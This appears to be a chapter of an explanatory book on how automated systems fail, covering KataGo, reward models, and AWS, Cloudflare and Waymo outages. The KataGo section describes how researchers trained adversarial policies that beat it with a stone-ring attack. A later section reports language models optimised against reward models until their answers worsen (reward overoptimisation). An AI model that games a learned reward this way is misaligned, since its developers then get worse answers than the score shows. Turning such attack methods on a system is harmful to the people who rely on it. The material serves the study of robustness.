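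The study did not measure whether the alerts save lives. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the revised model. More than 100 organizations were still using the original.

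## A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak strategy

The flu model became unreliable when people searched differently, and the sepsis alarm when the mix of patients changed. A program can also fail when nothing around it has changed, if an opponent steers it into situations that were rare in its training. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97 percent of games, even though amateurs could beat that opponent.

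Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and an empty crossing next to a group is called a liberty. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, has a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program searches ahead from the current position, adding one new position at a time. It spends most of the search on moves to which the network gives a high probability or that have led to good estimates so far, and usually plays the move it has explored most. Researchers measure search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined. With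 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

KataGo's network learns from games that the program plays against itself. It learns to predict the winner and to favour the moves that the search ranked highest. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, calls this useful cycle a positive feedback loop.

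But the loop improves play only in positions that come up when KataGo plays itself. Both sides have the same habits, and if neither tries a manoeuvre, the network gets no examples of how to answer it. In theory, idealised self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program plays a limited number of games and sees a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² positions.

### Training an attacker

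Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It could make only legal moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy can, but their program did not use the network's weights.

The attacker started with a random network and played against fixed versions of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker that always loses learns little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As its results improved, they moved it to stronger versions, and then to versions that used more search.

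A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while a few of the attacker's stray stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Human players would agree to remove such stones, but under the computer rules KataGo was using, the stones cancelled the territory. This attacker was trained with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

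The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and got a very different attacker, which captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. Training it took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo still lost 82 percent of games with a million visits and 72 percent with ten million, though these two figures are rough because each comes from only 50 games. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

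This attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no ranking can put every player above those it usually defeats.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

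### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes the attack in three steps. The attacker forms a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds the stones KataGo used to do so.

Suppose KataGo is playing Black and has 16 stones in a closed square ring, five to a side. White fills all nine crossings inside except the middle one. Another 20 crossings touch the ring from outside, and White has safe stones on 17 of them. The ring therefore has three liberties, all outside, and White's inside group has one.

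It is Black's turn, and the right move is to play on the middle crossing. This takes the inside group's last liberty, so Black removes its eight white stones. The ring gains eight liberties and is safe.

But suppose Black plays elsewhere three times in a row. White fills one of the three outside liberties after each move and captures all 16 stones with the third. Black could have saved the ring on any of those three turns by playing in the middle.

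The rings in real games are larger and less regular, but the defence is usually still to capture the inside group first. An amateur can do this almost every time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring. This is a silent failure, because the estimate changes too late to act on.

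In a discussion of the online essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested what may go wrong inside KataGo's network. The network is convolutional, meaning it is built mainly from layers that each pass information only between neighbouring crossings. A simple way for such a network to count a long group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each new liberty. The total stops growing at the end of a line of stones, but on a ring it returns to where it started and keeps growing. In the example, the total is 3 after one lap of 16 steps and 9 after three laps, and a group with nine liberties would not need urgent defence.

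Counting stones correctly requires a record of which ones have already been counted. Programmers make the same mistake of omitting such a record when they write a routine that follows links without tracking where it has been. The routine works on branching shapes but fails on loops. The ants in a mill similarly renewed their trail with every lap.

There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. When Wu edited positions to break the ring, KataGo usually judged them correctly, even if the inside group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was similar until layer 26, where a few channels differed sharply. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results locate the error but don't show what the channels compute. Wu said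 he was more than 70 percent confident in the general explanation, but had no direct confirmation of the count.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring already on the board, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 percent of its games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

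Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. For the second repair, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. They then trained a new attacker against each repaired program.

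| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no repair (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no repair (2022) | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions (December 2023) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions (May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% |
| Trained on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
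| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 figures show that 17 months of training on ring positions (December 2022 to May 2024) had not removed the weakness. The attackers differ from row to row, so the higher figures for that month do not mean that the repair had got worse.

One attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo without using a ring. It led KataGo to give up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade that capture. KataGo lost 91 percent of these games at 512 visits, although its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

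The nine-round defence weakened the program's ordinary play, and the repaired version lost 66 percent of ordinary games to the KataGo version it had started from. With some search, it nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against. But an attacker trained with less than 5 percent as much computation, and without access to the intermediate versions, beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 visits. That attacker won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the repair did make attacks harder.

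The attacker had the advantage of moving last, even though finding an attack in each round took far more computation than learning to resist it, about 18 times as much over the whole procedure. The attacker needed only one kind of ring that still worked, whereas the defender had to prepare for every kind in advance. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the shape of the inside group, which hardly matter to a human defender.

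The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. If the whole problem were that the network passes information only between neighbours, a transformer should have avoided it, because it doesn't have that restriction. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know what such a test would show. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause.

Self-play can't be the whole cause either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack had a 70 percent chance of succeeding against the ordinary convolutional network and a 24 percent chance against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The ordinary network had the weakness without any self-play. Like KataGo, it was trained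 on data in which large rings are very rare, and this part of Wu's explanation still looks right. The mixed design is less convincing as a repair, because nobody in that test trained a new attacker against it, and KataGo had also resisted old attacks.

A network may also play a wrong move after some of its layers have found the right one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained in a similar way. On some puzzles, the middle layers found the winning move, and later layers replaced it with a safer one. Weakening this preference for safety recovered most of the lost solutions. Nobody has shown that KataGo overrides a correct count like this, but the possibility makes it harder to infer the faulty computation from the moves alone.

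The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to the versions people use now. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5, from May 2026, list experimental support for training transformers. Transformers may make the program stronger, but Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that they alone would remove the weakness.

### Average skill and the worst case

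Defenders of KataGo can reply that these positions almost never occur unless someone deliberately creates them. Wu estimates that large, dangerous rings appear in fewer than 0.1 percent of natural games. Even if KataGo lost every such game, it would lose at most one extra game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The flaw hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, and it might not be worth training KataGo to count in a more complicated way.

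This is a good defence of KataGo as a study partner, as it was of the simplex method, but it holds only if nobody looks for the bad cases. If an attacker can produce a ring in nearly every game, a program that would otherwise lose one game in 1,000 loses nearly all of them. A win rate describes a program's results against certain opponents and, unlike a worst-case guarantee, sets no limit on how badly it can do against others.

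Another objection is that the attacker needed a great deal of computation and unlimited practice against a copy of its victim. One commenter doubted that someone who had first questioned a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times could really be said to have beaten him. That is a fair point about who plays better, but it is less reassuring about reliability, because the search has to succeed only once. Pelrine needed no computer after he had learned the method. The attacker also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against a third program, ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either, while a player that loses to amateurs should have won practically none. Programs that different teams had trained separately shared the same weakness, which makes it a common-mode failure.

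Other games give similar results. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that programs for the card game *Legends of Code and Magic* that were closely matched against each other had results 28 percentage points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The researchers trained only one such opponent for each program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that fighting-game agents trained against varied opponents were harder to exploit than one trained alone. Human players could still beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

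### When a system finds its own weak spots

Many AI systems choose whatever scores highest on a learned measure of quality, so they may find the cases where the measure is wrong even without an adversary looking for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem *extremal Goodhart*, one of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. In the extremal form, the measure is correlated with the goal in ordinary cases, but optimisation moves the system into unusual cases where it no longer is.

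Researchers have measured this in language models. A reward model is a network trained on people's preferences to score answers, and developers train a language model to produce answers that it scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people, and the researchers optimised answers for the score from a different reward model, the proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

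For training by reinforcement learning, this formula describes the gain in the gold score:

gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before the training. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, and natural logarithms, the gain is 1 at d = 1 and peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5. It falls to zero at d = 12.2, and more training makes the answers worse than they were at the start. Whatever the constants, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the value of d at which it peaks.

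The 2022 study attributes the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, and illustrates this with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training examples, the model will give higher scores to ever longer answers, including ones far longer than any in those examples, where extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the numerical example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3, which delays the decline but does not prevent it. The gold score came from another network, so the experiment shows how the scores of two networks diverge, and only indirectly what people would have thought of the answers.

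The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The same formula fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much more data would postpone the decline.

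El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of a measure is useless for the intended goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors in the measure are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal, and again find an example of harmful optimisation when large errors are common enough.

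If a score is never wrong by more than one point, the answer with the highest score can be at most two points worse than the best answer. Now suppose the score is exact for most answers but 50 points too high for one in a million. A search through 10,000 answers has about a 1 percent chance of including one of these overrated answers. A search through ten million will almost certainly include one, and may select it however bad it is. The average error is only 0.00005 points, and a test on 10,000 ordinary answers would probably find no error.

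## The Amazon and Cloudflare outages of 2025

An opponent found KataGo's weakness by searching for it, but no attacker was involved in the large outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare in autumn 2025. Much of the internet depends on both companies. AWS rents out computers, databases and other services. On 19 and 20 October, one slow program set off more than half a day of failures at AWS. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its outage came on 18 November, when a change to its database permissions made a file too long for the programs that read it.

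### An old plan overwrites a new one

Computers find each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that turns a name such as dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com into the numerical addresses of machines. That name leads to DynamoDB, a database that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs in Northern Virginia and many other AWS services use. AWS uses programs to keep the hundreds of thousands of DNS records for such a service up to date.

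AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how these programs work. A planner monitors the load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests, and regularly writes a new plan listing which load balancers each domain name should point to. Three "enactors" in separate groups of data centres copy the latest plan into the DNS records. They work independently so that the others can continue if one fails. If two try to update the same record at once, one has to wait and try again.

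Before an enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then goes through all the names without checking again. Shortly before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, one enactor ran into unusually long delays. With invented plan numbers, this is what followed:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, starts work and gets held up.
2. The planner writes plans 101 to 150.
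3. Enactor B takes plan 150 and quickly applies it to every name.
4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. A reaches DynamoDB's main name and writes plan 100 over plan 150.
6. The clean-up deletes plan 100, and every address disappears from the record.

The design depended on each enactor finishing its plan before another enactor applied a newer one, which usually happened because the work took little time. This time, A's check was correct when A made it but out of date by the time A acted on it, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use error. AWS had also made each update a transaction, which ensured that all the addresses in a record came from one plan, but not that the plan was the newest. Comparing the plan numbers again inside the transaction would have stopped A at step 5.

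The clean-up depended on a related condition, that no record still used a very old plan. Without the clean-up, DynamoDB would have had an outdated list of load balancers until an enactor applied the next plan, but many of those load balancers would probably still have worked. Deleting the plan in use removed every address and left the system in an inconsistent state in which no enactor could apply any later plan. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

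Ariane 5's two guidance units failed together because they were identical, but in the Amazon outage the redundancy itself made the fault possible. The fault required one enactor to overtake another, which could not have happened with a single enactor working through one plan at a time.

### Leases that expired in the queue

The engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. and had restored all the records by 2:25. But customers could not start new virtual machines normally for another eight hours.

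The virtual machines run on physical servers. Manager programs keep a lease on each server, which is a time-limited record that a manager is in charge of it. To keep the lease, the manager must complete a check on the server every few minutes, and the check needs DynamoDB. During the DynamoDB outage, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, but a server without a lease could not take new ones.

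When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to set up new leases across the whole fleet. The fleet had so many servers that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager handles 100 lease requests a minute in order of arrival. After five minutes, a request expires and a new one joins the back of the queue, but the manager still spends time on the expired request when its turn comes. After the outage, 2,000 servers need leases at once. This example omits renewals for simplicity.

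| Minute | Expired requests waiting | Live requests waiting | Servers with leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 15 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 500 |

The manager handles 500 servers in the first five minutes. After that, every request it reaches has already expired, so it works at full speed without granting any leases, while the queue grows by 1,000 requests every five minutes. It would have caught up by itself after 17 minutes if there had been 900 servers, but it would never have caught up with 1,100.

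This is a *metastable failure*, in which a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state and the system's own reactions keep it there after the shock has passed. An ant mill similarly continues after the rain that separated the ants from their column has stopped. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced metastable failure as a common framework for failures that look different. In the example, a manager with more than 1,000 servers is vulnerable, but it may work perfectly for years as long as its leases never all expire together.

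AWS says the managers entered "congestive collapse". It does not use the word "metastable", but the definition fits well, since the managers stayed stuck after the database was working again. Engineers had no established procedure for recovering them. After trying several other measures, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease. In the invented example, clearing the queue after 15 minutes and then admitting 400 servers every five minutes would give the other 1,500 their leases in 18 minutes.

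*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, counted at least four earlier failures of this kind among 15 major AWS outages in a decade. The team searched more than 600 public incident reports from various companies and found 21 metastable failures, which most commonly lasted four to ten hours (Huang, 2022). The count is small because it includes only incidents that companies described publicly in enough detail to classify. Brooker (2021) welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper but thought it overstated the novelty of the idea, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

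Researchers also disagree about what keeps the failure going. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is a symptom, and that the cause is a cycle of components that disrupt one another as each tries to recover from a shock. Whether the cycle sustains itself depends on the order in which the system does its work. They simulated a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, from clients that resend a request after four steps without a reply. After a long enough surge, the server keeps answering repeats of requests it has already served. Giving original requests priority over repeats can prevent this without turning any clients away.

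The lease example supports them. If the manager discarded expired requests but had the same load and speed, all 2,000 servers would have leases after 20 minutes. But the older description is useful during an outage, when engineers can reduce the load immediately and may not have time to redesign the queue.

Five months before the AWS outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) proposed a way to predict when a service is vulnerable, using queueing theory, simulations and emulated services. Amazon's research site hosts the paper. To foresee the danger this way, an engineer would still have had to think of modelling the lease managers after a long database outage.

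### Health checks that removed healthy machines

Restoring the leases led to a third problem. Each new virtual machine needs network settings before it can communicate, and the program that distributes them had hours of delayed changes to work through, so new machines started without working connections.

Some new servers began checking the health of AWS's network load balancers before the servers' own network settings had arrived. Their checks failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. The checking system removed both from the DNS records, then restored them when the next check succeeded. This switching added to the system's load until the checks ran late, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service.

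The rule assumes that a failed check means a broken machine and that only a few machines fail at once. Suppose ten machines share 600 requests a second and each can handle 100. If the rule removes three, the remaining seven can still handle the load. If it removes five, the rest can handle only 500 requests a second, so one request in six fails even though all ten machines work.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a metastable failure at a gaming company in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. The problem with Amazon's health checks looks similar, but it is unclear whether it would also have continued after its cause was gone. The delays in the network settings that caused it lasted until 10:36 a.m., and engineers had already brought the healthy machines back by switching off automatic failover at 9:36.

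Automatic repair also stalled in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Redshift replaces a machine when its credentials expire, but new machines were unavailable, so some customers' databases were stuck waiting for replacements. AWS restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

### A file with too many features

Cloudflare's bot management system estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. A trained model scores the request, and the site's owner can use the score to block bots. The model uses a list of traits, called features, stored in a file. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines so that the system can respond quickly to new bots.

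*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by Cloudflare's chief executive (Prince, 2025), traced the failure to the query that built this file. The query listed the columns of a table called `http_requests_features` without specifying a database. A second database held the underlying tables, but their columns had not appeared in the query's results until that day. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began making those tables visible as part of a security improvement. The query then returned the columns from both databases, which filled the file with duplicates.

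The program that read the file reserved memory for 200 features in advance, to save time. It normally used about 60, so the limit seemed generous. Prince says the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to pass 200. He does not explain the difference.

When the file exceeded the limit, the check correctly returned an error. The code that called it used `unwrap`, a Rust method that stops the program if an operation's result is an error. Whoever wrote that line had assumed that a file made by Cloudflare would always be valid.

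The failure was hard to diagnose because it came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on where the query ran, and the network could recover for a while and then fail again. The team suspected an attack, more so because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. Engineers replaced the file with an older copy at 14:30, and all services were working normally by 17:06.

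As service recovered, users who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel all tried again. Their attempts, together with automatic retries, slowed the panel down for most of an hour, until engineers added capacity.

### An error page or a score of zero

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one. The same file broke both. The new proxy stopped and returned error pages. The old one kept running without errors but gave every request a bot score of zero.

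The new proxy failed with visible errors, while the old one produced wrong scores without reporting an error. On the old proxy, a site that blocks scores below 30, for example, would have turned away real visitors along with the bots, and its owner could easily have mistaken this for a wave of bots. A site that did not use the scores was unaffected on the old proxy, but on the new one it could go offline because of a feature it had never used. At 13:05, while still looking for the cause, engineers reduced the damage by moving two services to the old proxy, although it had the same fault.

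A silent failure can therefore do less harm than a loud one if few people depend on the wrong answer. The old proxy would have caused even less harm if it had marked the score as missing, because each customer's rules could then have treated it differently from a low score.

AWS's customer support site shows how a fallback can miss a silent failure. During the October outage, the site moved to another region as planned. It could bypass the system that supplies account details if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the site kept using it and blocked legitimate customers from their support cases for almost three hours.

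### Remedies and later outages

AWS switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, a test of the lease managers' recovery, and a throttle that slows incoming work based on queue length. The test and the throttle directly address the metastable failure. The test matters most because a lease manager that works under normal conditions may still fail to recover from a long outage.

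Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks users' input and to add more global kill switches, which turn off a feature everywhere at once. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, a kill switch caused the next outage. Cloudflare was increasing the amount of each request that its firewall inspects, to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability (Cloudflare, 2025). During the gradual rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off with a second change, which reached the whole network within seconds.

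The kill switch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. It skipped the rule correctly. Later code then tried to read the results the rule would have produced and crashed because they did not exist. The outage affected 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. This time the old proxy returned errors while the new one kept working, so which proxy was safer depended on the fault.

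Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because every system will eventually do something unexpected and its operators need ways to change it while it runs. This defense seems right. The switch had an untested condition, and the system that delivered it did not let engineers catch the problem on a few machines first.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* pointed out in December that both of the company's outages followed a configuration change that reached data centres in hundreds of cities at once. The company already released new software in stages and now planned to do the same with configuration. In spring 2026 it reported that it had finished. Most changes now reach a small share of traffic first, and the system reverses them automatically if errors rise. If a program receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one,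 an approach Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no good file is available, the program either blocks traffic or passes it through without the feature, whichever is less harmful. Engineers may no longer use `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts.

Keeping an old file also relies on the assumption that the file is still good enough. A list of bot features from five minutes ago almost certainly is good enough. A list of machine addresses becomes less reliable with age, though even an old one would have been better for DynamoDB than an empty record.

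This work led to another outage before it was complete. On 20 February 2026, a new clean-up task started deleting blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task was meant to replace a risky manual process. It requested the addresses labelled `pending_delete` but gave the label no value. The server treated the empty value as no label and returned every customer's addresses, which the task then began to delete. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not a task that made changes by itself. The task deleted about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it, and full recovery took more than six hours from the start of the incident.

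This closely resembles the earlier failures. AWS's clean-up also deleted something in use because it relied on a condition it did not check, and Cloudflare's November query also lacked a filter and returned too much. In a smaller incident listed among Cloudflare's post-mortems, a change in the order of some records in its DNS answers broke the service for some client programs, which had evidently relied on the old order.

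The later AWS incidents look different. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* reports that overheating in one data centre caused an outage in Northern Virginia in May 2026. Amazon attributed a minor interruption in December 2025 to misconfigured access controls and rejected a Financial Times report that blamed AI. *AWS meldet Verbindungsprobleme in der Region US-EAST-1* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports connection problems in the Virginia region on 15 November 2026, but being in the same region does not mean they had the same cause. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) found that software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems caused more of the year's major outages than cyberattacks did.

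### Highly optimized tolerance

Both companies had prepared carefully for some kinds of trouble, such as the loss of a data centre or an attack by bots, but their outages began with a routine delay at Amazon and a permissions change at Cloudflare. A theory proposed by the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle predicts this combination. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* argues that the same process of design or natural selection that makes systems robust against the hazards they were tuned for also makes them extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes.

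Carlson and Doyle's model is a forest on a grid. A spark lands on one square, and if a tree is there, it burns along with every tree connected to it. The forester leaves some squares empty as firebreaks so that as many trees as possible survive on average. The best layout puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. In simulations, such layouts saved more than 90 percent of the grid's capacity, far more than random planting did.

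Suppose a forest has 90 hectares in the west and 90 in the east, nine out of ten sparks land in the west, and the forester can divide the forest into at most 12 patches. The best division is nine patches of 10 hectares in the west and three of 30 in the east, for an average loss of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 hectares per spark. Twelve equal patches would lose 15. But if the weather changes and nine out of ten sparks land in the east, the optimized forest loses 28 hectares per spark on average, while the equal patches still lose 15. A single tree growing in a firebreak in the east can also join two patches, so that one fire burns 60 hectares.

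Carlson and Doyle named computer networks as an example, because they tolerate the loss of a router or a line but are very sensitive to software bugs. They also mentioned Ariane 5. Cloudflare's reserved memory fits the theory well. It made the program faster and had room for three times the usual number of features, but exceeding that limit stopped the program completely. The missing filter in the query fits less well, because it was an oversight and didn't make anything faster.

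Most published criticism concerns another of Carlson and Doyle's claims, that optimization explains why the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow a power law, in which each doubling of size makes events rarer by the same factor. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, calculated that in the forest model, quadrupling a size threshold should make fires above it eight times rarer. In records of real forest fires, it makes them only about twice as rare. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that the model produces its power law only by assuming at least two other power laws.

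Newman and colleagues also showed that the power law depends on the forester caring only about average yield. A forester who wants to avoid large losses will choose a layout without very large patches. In their simulation, this reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888, even for a very cautious forester. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the cautious layout would also do better when firebreaks have gaps or sparks land in unexpected places.

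These objections don't refute the claim about fragility, but it is hard to test. Engineers fix the problems they expect, so most remaining failures will be unexpected, whether or not anyone has optimized the system. Carlson and Doyle wrote that it is difficult to predict which details will matter. Their theory gives a reason to expect hidden weak points, but it would not have led anyone to the stale check at AWS or the missing filter at Cloudflare.

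Newman and colleagues' cautious forester is more useful in practice, because smaller patches limit the damage from undiscovered faults. Cloudflare's staged changes and its separate copies of services for different groups of customers work like firebreaks. But staging delays protection against new attacks, and Cloudflare had sent such changes everywhere at once to avoid that delay. In February 2026 the clean-up task removed addresses gradually, and an engineer stopped it after it had removed a quarter of them.

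## Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout, in floods and near school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars share their software, as the machines at Amazon and Cloudflare do, so a flaw in one car is usually a flaw in hundreds. When the software can't determine what to do, a car can send a request for advice to a person, but Waymo has far fewer advisers than cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited in intersections. Between that month and June 2026, Waymo also decided on three recalls after its cars drove past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes.

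### Where the cars may drive and whom they can ask

Engineers call a driverless car's range of application its *operational design domain*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, defines this as the conditions in which the makers designed the system to operate. These can include particular places, weather, times of day, and kinds of road or traffic. For example, a company might approve its cars for the streets of one mapped city, in rain but not in snow.

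Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on a widely used scale of automation. A Level 4 car does all the driving within its domain, and if something fails it must come to a safe stop without anyone taking over, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board.

*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. At Waymo, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, the car sends a question, an agent replies with the safest action, and the car normally proceeds. The agent does not steer. Remote agents are a *fallback*, meaning something that takes over when the main procedure stops or requests help.

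### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation helped cause a blackout across about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars, about 1,000 of them in the city, to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns.

This rule mostly worked. Three days later, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to go, and the outage produced "a concentrated spike in these requests". The agents fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer held up traffic.

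CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* cites 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections, but the true number may be higher. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that a lawyer for Waymo declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, calling the figure a trade secret. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* recounts testimony from the city's head of emergency management that police had to help move cars at four or more intersections, and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

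Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages. They were a sensible precaution for a small fleet, but they relied on an agent being free to answer, and Waymo had not adjusted them as its fleet grew.

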